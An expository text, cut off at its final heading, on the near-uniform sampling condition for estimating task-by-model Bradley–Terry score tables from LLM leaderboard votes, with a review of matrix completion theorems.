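# Sampling conditions for pairwise comparison designs: how often each task and model pair must be observed

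## Comparison data, score tables and the sampling condition

A pairwise comparison records which of two alternatives a person prefers, but not how good either one is. The standard method for turning such records into rankings is the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and its formulation by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and describes uses in sport, psychological measurement and the study of voting. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor submits a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and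 drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

A single leaderboard averages over everything people ask, but someone choosing a model for coding wants a ranking for coding. Statisticians have therefore begun to estimate tables of scores, with one score for each combination of task and model. Votes are spread thinly over such a table, and unevenly, because users decide what to ask and some models get far more traffic than others. Theorems about the accuracy of the estimates therefore assume a sampling condition on how often each comparison occurs. The usual condition is that no task and no pair of models receives far fewer votes than it would under an even split.

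### From votes to a score table

Each observation consists of a task t, two models m and m', and a vote Y, which equals 1 if the voter prefers m and 0 if the voter prefers m'. The task is a category such as coding or creative writing. It cannot be a single prompt because different pairs of models almost never answer the same prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes about one release of Arena data. The records that LMArena (2025) published also include ties and votes that both answers were bad. Extensions of the basic model can handle ties, but the theory below concerns the two-way vote.

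Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, collect the unknown abilities in a score table Θ with d_t rows, one per task, and d_m columns, one per model. The entry Θ_tm is the score of model m on task t. Scores and votes are linked by the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(Y = 1) = σ(Θ_tm − Θ_tm'), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 raises that chance to 62%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Arena computes its ratings with this scoring model. The scoring model's main restriction is that it places all models for a task on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences, which Fang and colleagues list as a known limit of the approach.

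An invented table with four tasks and four models will serve for the rest of the section.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Creative writing | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Instruction following | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

A vote between A and D on coding depends on 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2, so A wins with probability 88%. For proofs it helps to express "pick out this difference" as a matrix. Let e_t be the vector with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and define e_m and e_m' in the same way. The design matrix of the vote is

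X = e_t(e_m − e_m')ᵀ.

The matrix X has the same shape as Θ, and its only nonzero entries are +1 in column m and −1 in column m' of row t. Multiplying X and Θ entry by entry and adding up the products gives ⟨X, Θ⟩ = Θ_tm − Θ_tm', the quantity inside σ. Estimating Θ from votes therefore means recovering a matrix from many noisy readings of the form ⟨X, Θ⟩. Lu and Negahban (2014) had already set up the problem this way, up to a scaling factor, in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, with users in place of tasks and items in place of models.

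A cell is one task together with one unordered pair of models. Each vote samples a cell rather than an entry of Θ. The invented table has 16 entries but 4 × 6 = 24 cells, and the gap widens quickly as the number of models grows, because the number of pairs, d_m(d_m − 1)/2, grows with its square.

### Why each row must sum to zero

Adding 3 to every coding score in the table gives model A 4.0, B 3.5, C 2.5 and D 2.0, but leaves every difference, and therefore every winning probability, unchanged. Lu and Negahban point out that even infinite data would not resolve this ambiguity. In matrix terms, adding a constant a_t to row t changes ⟨X, Θ⟩ by a_t − a_t = 0. Each task has its own constant, so the votes leave d_t numbers undetermined.

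The usual remedy is to centre each row by subtracting its mean. Of all the versions of the row that fit the votes equally well, this selects the one whose scores sum to zero. The mean of 4.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0 is 3.0, and subtracting it restores the coding row printed above. Another convention fixes one model's score. LMArena, for example, kept mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1114 so that leaderboards from different months would share a scale. The choice of convention does not affect differences within a task.

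A centred score measures distance from the average model on the same task, so A's scores of 2.0 in mathematics and 1.0 in coding show that A is further above the average of these four models in mathematics, not that A is better at mathematics than at coding. Adding a strong fifth model would lower the other four models' centred scores on each task but leave the differences between them unchanged.

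Centring removes only this ambiguity, so it is enough only if the comparisons within a task connect all its models, directly or through intermediaries. If voters compared only A with B and C with D, that task's data alone would not determine the gap between the two groups.

### Low rank and incoherence

Suppose the table has 200 tasks and 200 models. After centring, it contains 200 × 199 = 39,800 unknown numbers. With 60,000 votes, there are about 1.5 votes per unknown, and each vote is a noisy yes or no. Fitting each task separately would require estimating 199 free scores from about 300 votes.

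Assuming that the rows resemble each other makes it possible to infer score gaps that were not observed. In the invented table, the mathematics row is twice the coding row, and the instruction-following row is the sum of the coding and creative-writing rows. All four rows are mixtures of two profiles, so the table has rank 2. In general, a table of rank r arises from r hidden factors. These may be something like reasoning ability or command of style, although such names are interpretations and not part of the mathematics. Each task has r weights and each model has r strengths, one for each factor. Someone who knew the first three rows could find the weights for instruction following from two exact score gaps, then calculate the gaps for pairs that had not been compared on that task.

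Assuming low rank reduces the number of unknowns slightly in a small table and much more in a large one. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) notes that an n × n matrix of rank r has (2n − r)r free parameters. With n = 200 and r = 3 that is 1,191, which centring reduces to 1,188. The same 60,000 votes then amount to about 50 per unknown.

Whether real score tables have low rank has to be tested on data. Li and colleagues fitted scores for thirty models separately in each of ten Arena categories, and found that three factors captured more than 94% of the resulting table's energy, a measure of its variation. This is encouraging, but a table with ten rows cannot have more than ten factors. A table with hundreds of narrow tasks would be a harder test, and it is also where the low-rank assumption is needed most.

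Low rank alone does not ensure that a score table can be recovered from a small sample of comparisons. In an example from Lu and Negahban, the table is all zeros except for one +1 and one −1 in the same task's row. Its rank is 1, the lowest possible for a non-zero table, but only comparisons on that task involving at least one of those two models give information about the two entries. With 200 tasks and 200 models, that is 397 of nearly four million combinations of task and model pair, so 60,000 evenly spread votes would include about six informative ones. Six yes-or-no answers cannot establish that the +1 and −1 are there, and the other rows hold no information about them.

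Incoherence rules such tables out. The r factors together have a fixed amount of squared weight, r in total, to distribute over the d_t tasks, which makes r/d_t per task on average. Incoherence with parameter μ means that no task holds more than μ times this average, and likewise for models:

‖e_tᵀU‖² ≤ μr/d_t for every task t, and ‖e_mᵀV‖² ≤ μr/d_m for every model m.

The columns of U and V are the factors across tasks and across models, respectively, scaled to length one. Candès and Recht call the smallest μ that satisfies such a bound for given factors the coherence. It equals 1 when all tasks share the weight equally and reaches d_t/r when some factor can belong to one task alone. The table with the lone +1 and −1 has coherence 200 on the task side, the worst possible value. Informally, incoherence means that no task or model is so unusual that the rest of the table is useless for learning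 about it.

### The sampling condition in full

Incoherence restricts the scores. The sampling condition restricts the votes. Li and colleagues describe the arrival of a vote in two steps: first a task t comes up with probability ν_t, and then, within that task, an unordered pair {m, m'} comes up with probability π_t({m, m'}). The pair probabilities may differ from task to task. Together ν and π form the sampling law. The condition is that constants 0 < c_ν ≤ C_ν < ∞ and 0 < c_π ≤ C_π < ∞ exist, none of them depending on d_t, d_m or the number of votes n, such that for every task and every pair

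c_ν/d_t ≤ ν_t ≤ C_ν/d_t,

c_π/[d_m(d_m − 1)/2] ≤ π_t({m, m'}) ≤ C_π/[d_m(d_m − 1)/2].

An even split gives each of the d_t tasks a share of 1/d_t and each of the d_m(d_m − 1)/2 model pairs a share of 2/(d_m(d_m − 1)). Dividing a sampling probability by its even share gives the relative sampling probability, which is 1 for a task or pair sampled at the average rate, 3 for one sampled three times as often, and 0.1 for one sampled a tenth as often. The condition requires all relative sampling probabilities to lie between a lower and an upper bound that stay fixed as the table grows. Li and colleagues call this near-uniform sampling.

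Suppose c = 1/2 and C = 2 for both tasks and pairs. On a platform with ten tasks, each task must receive between 5% and 20% of the votes. With 200 tasks, the range is 0.25% to 1%. A cell's sampling probability is the product of its task and pair probabilities, so it can be anywhere from 1/4 to 4 times what it would be under uniform sampling. The condition therefore allows the most sampled cell to receive up to sixteen times the votes of the least sampled.

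A second assumption bounds the scores, |Θ_tm| ≤ B, which keeps winning probabilities away from 0% and 100%. A vote whose outcome is nearly certain carries little information, however often it occurs. Together, the two assumptions ensure that every cell provides a comparable amount of information, which the proof of the error bound requires.

Li and colleagues adopt the condition to obtain "clean theoretical rates", and they add that the lower bounds prevent any task or direction of comparison from going unobserved in the limit. They do not argue that platforms satisfy it. A companion paper, *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026), describes real votes as "neither balanced nor uniform", because popular models appear in many more battles than weak or new ones and users' interests influence the prompts.

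### Relative shares and empty cells

The lower bounds require the ratio of each sampling probability to its even share to stay away from zero. The probabilities themselves can go to zero as the table grows. Under perfectly even sampling, a given cell has probability 1/4,350 in a table of 10 tasks and 30 models, and 1/3,980,000 in a table of 200 tasks and 200 models, yet the condition holds at every size with every constant equal to 1. Conversely, a probability can be positive at every size and still violate the condition. For example, a niche task whose share of the votes is 1/d_t² gets 1% among 10 tasks, which is a tenth of an even share. Among 200 tasks it gets 0.0025%, which is 1/200 of an even share, and as tasks are added the ratio eventually falls below any fixed positive c_ν.

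The condition therefore rules out little for one platform at one moment. Any table of fixed size with no zero probabilities satisfies it for some constants, because we can set the lower constants to the smallest relative probabilities in the table. We can only judge whether Arena's traffic is near-uniform after specifying the constants. The number of votes that Li and colleagues require for their theorems also depends on these constants, so a tiny c_π can satisfy the condition but leave a guarantee with no practical value.

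The other misreading is that a cell with positive probability must appear in the data. A cell with probability p stays empty after n votes with probability (1 − p)^n, roughly e^(−np). Under uniform sampling with 200 tasks, 200 models and 60,000 votes, np is about 0.015, so about 98.5% of cells stay empty. A different sampling law could not do much better, because 60,000 votes can fill at most 60,000 of the 3.98 million cells. By the same calculation, the share of empty cells varies widely across the settings in Li and colleagues' experiments.

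| Setting | Tasks × models | Cells | Votes | Votes per cell | Empty cells if sampling is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena data, all votes | 10 × 30 | 4,350 | 81,150 | 18.7 | practically none |
| Arena data, thinned to 2% | 10 × 30 | 4,350 | 1,623 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Simulation, most votes | 50 × 50 | 61,250 | 32,000 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Simulation, fewest votes | 50 × 50 | 61,250 | 4,000 | 0.07 | 94% |
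| Large table (hypothetical) | 200 × 200 | 3,980,000 | 60,000 | 0.015 | 98.5% |

The full Arena data average about 19 votes per cell, which looks like enough, but Li and colleagues kept only the thirty most frequently compared models, and votes may be spread unevenly among them. A cell with a tenth of the even share would have an expected count of 1.9 votes and a 15% chance of receiving none. The whole leaderboard of November 2026 has 427 models and therefore 90,951 pairs. If its nine million votes were spread evenly, there would be about ten per cell with ten tasks, and about one for every two cells with 200 tasks. Users of such tables want finer tasks, which push the data towards the bottom of the table above.

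Estimation can still work when most cells are empty. In the hypothetical large table, each task still collects about 300 votes, each model appears in about 600, and each combination of task and model appears in about three. Low rank lets an estimator pool these votes. The lower bounds therefore apply to the distribution that generates the votes. They ensure that no part of the table is systematically undersampled, but do not guarantee votes in any particular cell of the sample.

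Near-uniform sampling is not needed for a single ranking, with no tasks to distinguish. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) let each pair among n models have its own probability of being compared. They prove that, when the true scores stay within a bounded range, all estimated differences converge together as long as the smallest of these probabilities exceeds (log n)/n by a further logarithmic factor. The level (log n)/n is where randomly chosen pairs begin to connect all the models. The result sets no upper bound on the probabilities, so some pairs may be compared with certainty while others are compared with a probability that shrinks towards zero, which near-uniform sampling would forbid.

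A score table is harder to estimate because many rankings must be estimated at once and a low-rank structure must link them. Li and colleagues prove that near-uniform sampling is sufficient for estimating such a table. Their theorem does not settle whether this condition is also necessary. Estimates might inevitably break down as some relative sampling probabilities approach zero, or the condition might mainly make the proof easier.

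## Sampling conditions in matrix completion and one-bit matrix estimation

The near-uniform sampling condition comes from older work on matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a small sample of its entries. In the usual example, each row is a viewer, each column is a film, and most viewers have rated only a few films. An observation in matrix completion reveals one entry, usually with noise, whereas a vote gives a yes-or-no answer about the difference between two entries. The older theorems still explain the sampling condition well because their assumptions differ, and comparing them shows what the lower and upper bounds each do.

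Li and colleagues describe their lower bounds as "in the same spirit as standard sampling conditions" in earlier papers by Candès and Recht, by Sahand Negahban and Martin Wainwright, and by Mark Davenport and colleagues. Only Negahban and Wainwright assume a lower bound. The other two papers assume uniform sampling, a much stronger assumption, and theorems proved under it give no guarantee for even slightly uneven traffic.

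To make the theorems comparable, we state them for n observations of a d × d table of rank r whose entries lie in a fixed range. Uniform sampling gives each entry probability 1/d². We write c for the lower bound on the sampling probabilities relative to uniform, so every entry has probability at least c/d². The rates below omit constants that do not depend on d, r, n or c.

### Two theorems for uniform sampling

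Candès and Recht asked when noise-free entries determine the whole table. Finding the lowest-rank table that fits the data is computationally infeasible, so they minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values, also called the trace norm) instead. If the table is incoherent and the n observed positions are chosen uniformly at random, the minimiser equals the true table with high probability once n exceeds a constant times d^1.25 · r · log d. For d = 200 and r = 3, d^1.25 · r · log d is about 12,000, and the table has 40,000 entries. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) reduced the requirement to dr times a power of log d. This is close to the minimum, since no method can succeed with fewer entries than the table has free parameters.

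Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) study data closer to votes in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*. Each observed entry is a single bit, such as a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a positive answer is a fixed function of the underlying score. The logistic function is one of their two main examples. Each entry is observed independently with probability n/d². They fit the table by maximum likelihood, with limits on its nuclear norm and its largest entry, and prove that the mean squared error per entry is at most of order √(rd/n). The constant in this bound grows roughly exponentially with the largest score, because extreme scores make the answers nearly certain.

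Estimating the sizes of the entries requires randomness in the answers. If a positive score always produced a positive answer, the data could reveal only the signs of the entries. Similarly, if the better model won every vote, the votes would reveal the order of the models but not the gaps between them.

Davenport and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit on the error that holds for any set of n entries, random or not. So no choice of entries can improve the √(rd/n) rate for every table in their class. The rate is slow because the class includes tables that are only approximately low-rank. Halving the error bound at this rate takes four times as many observations, whereas under exact low rank the theorems below often give a rate of rd/n, which requires only twice as many.

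### How many observations it takes to reach every row

If the sample contains no entries from a row, no method can recover that row. Candès and Recht give the example of a rank-one table with entries x_i·y_j, in which only the first row depends on x_1. In a score table, a task without votes has unknown weights on the hidden factors, no matter how well the other tasks determine those factors.

Finding out how many observations will reach every row is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who receives random coupons and wants a full set. Suppose each observation lands in a given row with probability at least c/d. By the same calculation as for empty cells, that row remains unseen after n observations with probability at most e^(−nc/d). Summing over the d rows, the expected number of unseen rows is at most

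d · e^(−nc/d).

This bound falls to 1 at n = (d/c) · log d. With 200 rows, that is about 1,060 observations when c = 1 and 10,600 when c = 0.1.

| Observations | Expected unseen rows, at most (c = 1) | Expected unseen rows, at most (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,060 | 1.0 | 118 |
| 1,660 | 0.05 | 87 |
| 10,600 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 16,600 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

If the expected number of unobserved rows is 0.05, the chance of missing at least one row is at most 5%. The column for c = 0.1 describes a bad case, in which one row takes about 90% of the observations and all the others are at the lower bound. If only one row is rare, about 6,000 observations give a 95% chance of observing it at least once.

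With uniform sampling and a fixed rank, on the order of d log d observations are enough to observe every row at least once. Candès and Recht prove that this many observations also distinguish the true table from every alternative that differs from it by a change in its row factors or column factors. The logarithm is unavoidable because observing every row already requires it.

In score tables, it is usually easy to reach every task. With 60,000 votes in the hypothetical large table, every task would almost certainly get some votes at either value of c. But a task at the lower bound would get an average of 300 votes when c = 1 and 30 when c = 0.1, and its weights on three factors must be estimated from those votes. Reaching every cell is far harder. By the same formula, reaching all 3.98 million cells would take about 60 million votes, even under uniform sampling, and none of these theorems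 requires that many. The coupon-collector argument therefore supports a lower bound for each task and each model, but not for each cell.

### Weighted and unweighted error

The reason for a lower bound on every entry is the way in which theorems measure error. Let Δ_ij be the error in entry (i, j) and π_ij the probability that an observation lands there. Data constrain an estimate most where they are plentiful, so the guarantee that follows most directly concerns the weighted error

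E_w² = Σ π_ij Δ_ij².

This is the expected squared error at an entry drawn from the same sampling law. It is a sensible measure for a platform that wants to predict votes in its ordinary traffic. Someone who cares equally about every task and model needs the unweighted error

E² = (1/d²) Σ Δ_ij²,

which is the squared Frobenius error divided by the number of entries. If π_ij ≥ c/d² for every entry, then E_w² ≥ cE², and therefore

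E² ≤ E_w²/c.

Suppose that two of 200 tasks have relative sampling probability 0.1, and that a theorem guarantees a weighted error of E_w² = 0.01. Those two tasks hold 1% of the entries but receive only 0.1% of the observations. If the estimate is perfect elsewhere, the guarantee allows a mean squared error of 10 on these tasks. A typical error would then be 3.2 points, enough to make an even contest look like one that the favourite wins 96% of the time. The unweighted error over the whole table would be 0.1, ten times the weighted error. If the two tasks had zero probability of being sampled, the weighted guarantee would allow any error on them.

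Cai and Zhou (2016), in *Matrix completion via max-norm constrained optimization*, prove the two steps separately. They first show that, for noisy entries sampled under any law, their estimator's weighted error E_w² is at most of order √(rd/n). The estimator does not use the sampling probabilities. Adding the lower bound as an assumption then gives an unweighted error of order (1/c)·√(rd/n). They remark that the general bound reflects the fact that entries with smaller sampling probabilities are harder to recover.

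The lower bound plays a similar role in Negahban and Wainwright's *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion* (2010). They draw the row and column of each observation independently, so an entry's relative sampling probability is the product of a row factor and a column factor. Each factor must exceed a fixed positive constant but has no fixed upper limit. They bound the weighted error at order rd·log d/n for a table whose overall magnitude is fixed. Bounding the unweighted error requires dividing this by c, the product of the two lower bounds, which is only 0.09 if both equal 0.3.

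A product law is also restrictive because it would give every task on an evaluation platform the same mix of models, whereas Li and colleagues let the pair probabilities differ from task to task. Negahban and Wainwright also replace incoherence with a limit on "spikiness", the ratio of the largest entry to the root-mean-square entry, and weight both quantities by the sampling law. Cai and Zhou object that the weighting makes the assumption about the table depend on probabilities that are unknown in practice.

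### The price of a small lower bound

A factor of 1/c is the price of converting an existing weighted guarantee. Some estimators pay more, because the lower bound also enters the proof of the weighted guarantee. Klopp (2014), in *Noisy low-rank matrix completion with general sampling distribution*, assumes that every entry has probability at least c/d² and that no row or column receives more than L/d of the observations in total. The paper writes μ for 1/c. With a nuclear-norm penalty and no more observations than entries, the unweighted error is at most of order

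(L/c²) · rd·log d/n.

The square comes from combining two inequalities. Ignoring smaller terms, the proof shows that the weighted error E_w and the unweighted error E satisfy E_w² ≤ sE, where s is of order √(L·rd·log d/n). E appears on the right because the penalty is unweighted. The lower bound gives cE² ≤ E_w², so cE² ≤ sE, and hence E ≤ s/c and E² ≤ s²/c². Substituting E ≤ s/c into the first inequality gives E_w² ≤ s²/c. The bound on the squared error therefore has one factor of 1/c when the error is weighted and two when it is unweighted.

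*Matrix completion by singular value thresholding* (Klopp, 2018) shows the same pattern for a method that repeatedly fills in the missing entries and shrinks the singular values. Each entry is sampled at most once, with probability at least p, and the bounds contain 1/p for the weighted error and 1/p² for the unweighted error. A corollary covers sampling probabilities that lie between two fixed multiples of a common value, which is the closest classical counterpart of near-uniform sampling. The error is then of order rd/n, with no logarithmic factor, and Klopp proves that no method can achieve a better rate even under uniform sampling.

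At c = 0.1, the factor is 10 in Cai and Zhou's bound and 100 in Klopp's 2014 bound, but Klopp's bound falls faster as n grows. Ignoring constants, logarithms and L, Klopp's bound is smaller once n exceeds rd/c². With d = 200 and r = 3, this threshold is 600 observations for c = 1 and 60,000 for c = 0.1.

The second factor of 1/c is avoidable if the sampling probabilities are known. An analyst can keep each observation with probability (c/d²)/π_ij, which never exceeds 1 because of the lower bound. The retained observations are then equally likely to come from any entry, and cn of them remain on average. Applying Klopp's theorem to this uniform sample gives an error of order rd·log d/(cn), with a single factor of 1/c and no L. The procedure could keep only 6,000 of 60,000 observations at c = 0.1, and real sampling probabilities are rarely known. Inverse-probability weighting makes the same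 correction without discarding data. Still, the calculation shows that a lower bound alone can be enough, and that the 1/c² in Klopp's bound comes from the method rather than from the problem.

### Why oversampling needs a limit

A lower bound on sampling can be enough, but the nuclear-norm penalty is a reason to also limit how often anything is sampled. To prevent the estimate from fitting noise, the penalty must be at least as large as the largest singular value the noise can produce. A row that receives a share s of the n observations accumulates noise of size about √(s/n), so the most heavily sampled row sets a minimum for the penalty. The same penalty applies to the whole table, so it shrinks the estimates for rarely sampled rows by more than their own noise requires.

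Suppose that one of 200 tasks takes 20% of the observations. Its share is 40 times the average, so L = 40. With c held fixed, the penalty in Klopp's theorem then rises by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, and the bound on the mean squared error rises fortyfold. Uneven sampling can also hurt performance in practice, not just weaken the guarantee. Klopp introduced the assumption in response to work by Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Nathan Srebro (2010), who found that the standard nuclear norm can perform badly when some rows or columns are sampled with very high probability.

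Salakhutdinov and Srebro proposed weighting the nuclear norm by the row and column probabilities, and found that this worked better on Netflix film ratings. Negahban and Wainwright use such a penalty to avoid an upper bound. When the probabilities are unknown, the weights must be estimated from the data. Cai and Zhou describe a version by Rina Foygel and colleagues (2011) that averages each row's observed share with the even share 1/d, and does the same for columns, so that no weight falls below half its even value. This stabilises the penalty but adds no information about rarely sampled rows.

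Cai and Zhou replace the nuclear norm with the max-norm. A low-rank table can be factored in many ways into two sets of vectors, one for the rows and one for the columns. The max-norm is the smallest value, over all these factorisations, of the longest row vector's length times the longest column vector's length. It also equals the largest weighted nuclear norm over all possible row and column weightings, so bounding it bounds the weighted nuclear norm whatever the true row and column sampling frequencies are. The drawback is the slower √(rd/n) rate. Cai and Zhou leave open whether the max-norm can achieve the faster rate for exactly low-rank tables under Klopp's conditions.

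An upper bound on each entry is stricter than Klopp's limit on row and column totals. In a 200 × 200 table with L = 2, one entry could receive 0.5% of all observations, 200 times its even share, without pushing its row or column above the permitted 1%. Klopp's accuracy guarantee would still hold. Both Klopp and Cai and Zhou bound individual entries from above only to prove that no other method could achieve a substantially better rate. Near-uniform sampling includes such a bound for every model pair within a task, so in this respect it is stricter than the conditions of the classical accuracy theorems.

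| Result | Observations | Sampling law | Lower bound | Upper bound | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | exact entries | uniform | equal probabilities | equal probabilities | exact recovery once n exceeds order d^1.25 · r · log d |
| Davenport and colleagues | one bit per entry | uniform | equal probabilities | equal probabilities | unweighted error √(rd/n) |
| Negahban and Wainwright | noisy entries | row and column independent | each row and column | none | weighted error rd·log d/n |
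| Cai and Zhou | noisy entries | any | none for weighted error; every entry for unweighted | none | weighted error √(rd/n); unweighted (1/c)·√(rd/n) |
| Klopp, 2014 | noisy entries | any | every entry | row and column totals | unweighted error (L/c²)·rd·log d/n |
| Klopp, 2018, near-uniform case | noisy entries, each at most once | independent entries | every entry | every entry | unweighted error rd/n |

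### When extra observations do harm

Researchers use semi-random models to isolate the effect of oversampling. These models start with a uniform sample of entries, and an adversary then reveals additional correct entries. The adversary only adds information, so one might expect estimation to become easier.

Observing more entries cannot make recovery harder for the noise-free method of Candès and Recht. Their estimate is the table with the smallest nuclear norm among all tables that agree with the observed entries. Each additional entry rules out some candidates but never the true table, so if the true table was already the unique minimiser, it remains so.

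Non-convex methods, which represent the table as a product of two thin matrices and improve them step by step, lack this protection. They are much faster on large tables but can end at a local optimum. In *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary*, Yu Cheng and Rong Ge (2018) constructed cases where every entry has at least the sampling probability that the uniform theory requires, yet the extra observations create local optima far from the true table. To fix this, they reweight the observed entries before fitting so that the sample resembles a uniform one.

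Li and colleagues avoid this failure in the first stage of their procedure, which is a convex fit, so every local optimum is global. But that stage uses an ordinary nuclear-norm penalty, so observing a few tasks or models much more often than others can still require a penalty that is too large for the rest.

### Fixed patterns and selective voting

A lower bound on every entry's observation probability is sufficient for these guarantees, but recovery is sometimes possible when most of these probabilities are zero. Candès and Recht describe a sample consisting of r complete rows and r complete columns of a rank-r table. If the r × r block where they cross is invertible, a short formula gives all the remaining entries. For d = 200 and r = 3, this takes 1,191 entries, which equals the number of free parameters, and the other 97% of the table is never observed. The method fails if one of the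 required entries is missing, and inverting the block can greatly amplify noise.

Some later work assumes no sampling distribution and instead puts conditions on the observed pattern itself. *Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling* (2018) proves that nuclear-norm minimisation can recover the table exactly, even when the missing entries are unevenly distributed and correlated. Its main requirement, the isomeric condition, is that the rows observed in any one column must together span all r factors, and likewise for the columns observed in any one row. A further requirement limits how close the table can come to violating this condition. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) calls uniform sampling unrealistic, but notes that the behaviour of nuclear-norm methods under fixed patterns was still relatively unclear.

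Bhaskar and Javanmard (2015), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint*, represent the observed entries as a graph that links a row to a column when their shared entry is observed. They require every row to have the same number of observed entries, k, and all columns to have equal numbers of observed entries too. In a square table, the largest singular value of the 0–1 matrix marking the observed entries is then k, and they require the second-largest to be at most a constant times √k. These conditions rule out patterns that split into nearly separate blocks, but they do not require every entry to have a nonzero probability of being observed.

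Their error bound is of order r³/(p⁴d), where p is the observed fraction of the table. If p stays fixed, the bound improves faster with d than that of Davenport and colleagues. But it is informative only when p is at least of order d^(−1/4), which is about 27% for d = 200, ignoring constants. They attribute this requirement to their proof, since their method did well on sparser data in simulations. In another simulation, on a 200 × 200 table of rank 5, they varied two sampling probabilities while keeping their sum at 0.7. The error was smallest when both equalled 0.35 and grew as the difference between them increased. This agrees with the theory because uneven probabilities weaken the links between blocks.

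These conditions do not cover votes that go missing because of their outcome. In the model of Li and colleagues, sampling may favour strong models or popular tasks, but the recorded vote for a given task and pair must follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose that people who prefer model A are twice as likely to submit their vote as people who prefer model B. The odds in A's favour double in the recorded data, so A's estimated lead is too large by log 2, or about 0.69. If the models were equal, A would appear to win 67% of the time. Neither uniform sampling nor more votes collected in the same way would reduce this error.

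## How the lower bounds yield an error bound for pairwise comparisons

The matrix-completion theorems concern single entries, so they do not cover votes, which depend on differences between entries. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li and colleagues adapt the method of Negahban and Wainwright to votes. They first use a nuclear-norm fit to produce a table that is accurate on average, then run a series of small regressions to make every entry accurate.

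The first stage bounds the error by comparing the noise in the votes with the curvature, which is how fast the expected loss rises as the estimate moves away from the truth. Because of the noise, a wrong table can fit the sample better than the true one, but only if its expected loss is not much higher. The error is therefore at most about the noise divided by the curvature. The lower sampling bounds keep the curvature away from zero, and the upper sampling bounds limit the noise.

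### Squared gaps in a centred row

Let Δ be the estimated table minus the true one. Both tables have centred rows, so every row of Δ sums to zero. For any row z of length d_m, expanding the squares gives

Σ_{m<m'} (z_m − z_m')² = d_m Σ z_m² − (Σ z_m)²,

and in a centred row the last term is zero. The coding row of the invented table, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0, illustrates this. Its six squared gaps are 0.25, 2.25, 4, 1, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 10. Its squared entries add up to 2.5, and 4 × 2.5 is also 10.

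This identity turns errors in gaps back into errors in scores. But it gives every pair equal weight, whereas the votes weight each pair by its sampling probability. The lower bounds close this difference. The expected squared error in the gap that a random vote samples is

E⟨X, Δ⟩² = Σ_t ν_t Σ_{m<m'} π_t({m, m'}) (Δ_tm − Δ_tm')².

Replacing ν_t with c_ν/d_t and π_t({m, m'}) with 2c_π/(d_m(d_m − 1)) can only make the right-hand side smaller. The identity then applies to each row, and the factor d_m cancels:

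E⟨X, Δ⟩² ≥ 2c_ν c_π ‖Δ‖_F² / (d_t(d_m − 1)),

where ‖Δ‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. Li and colleagues state this result only up to a constant. Under uniform sampling both lower bounds equal 1 and the two sides are equal.

Since the table has d_t·d_m entries, the expected squared error in a sampled gap is at least 2c_ν c_π times the mean squared error per entry. This factor is 2 under uniform sampling and 0.5 when c_ν = c_π = 1/2. The inequality would fail without centring, because an error that is constant along each row does not change any gap.

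The derivation treats every pair as if it had the lowest permitted probability. This is conservative, because a rarely compared pair does little harm when other comparisons link the two models. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) therefore measures the effect of uneven sampling through the spectrum of the comparison graph, including its spectral gap.

### From expected curvature to the votes in hand

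The inequality concerns an average over all possible votes, but an estimator has only n of them. In the hypothetical table with 200 tasks, 200 models and 60,000 votes, about 5% of the task and model combinations, or 2,000, appear in no vote. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 1 for one of these unseen combinations and by −1/199 for each of the other models on that task, which keeps the row centred. Every gap in the sample is then correct, so the votes provide no evidence of the error. The inequality therefore cannot hold in the sample for every possible Δ.

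Li and colleagues prove that it does hold for errors that are spread out and close to low rank, a property called restricted strong convexity. They measure spread by spikiness (largest over root-mean-square entry), as Negahban and Wainwright do, and closeness to low rank by the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a table of rank 1 and at most √k for a table of rank k. Write d̄ for the larger of d_t and d_m. If the product of the two measures is at most a constant times √(n/(d̄ log(n d̄))), then with high probability

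(1/n) Σ ⟨X_i, Δ⟩² ≥ c ‖Δ‖_F²/(d_t d_m)

for all such Δ at once. The lone error above has rank 1 but a spikiness of about 200. With 60,000 votes, √(n/(d̄ log(n d̄))) is about 4, so the lone error is far outside the permitted range.

The proof shows that, over the permitted errors, the sample average never falls below half its expected value. The lower bounds set the expected value, and the upper bounds limit how far the sample average can differ from it. A smaller c_ν c_π lowers the expected value and proportionally shrinks the range of errors that the inequality covers.

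Errors outside the range need a separate argument. True and estimated scores both lie between −B and B, so no entry of Δ exceeds 2B in absolute value. A very spiky Δ therefore has a small root-mean-square entry and already satisfies the desired error bound. Lu and Negahban proved restricted strong convexity for votes in 2014, also with a limit on the largest score.

### Lopsided matches

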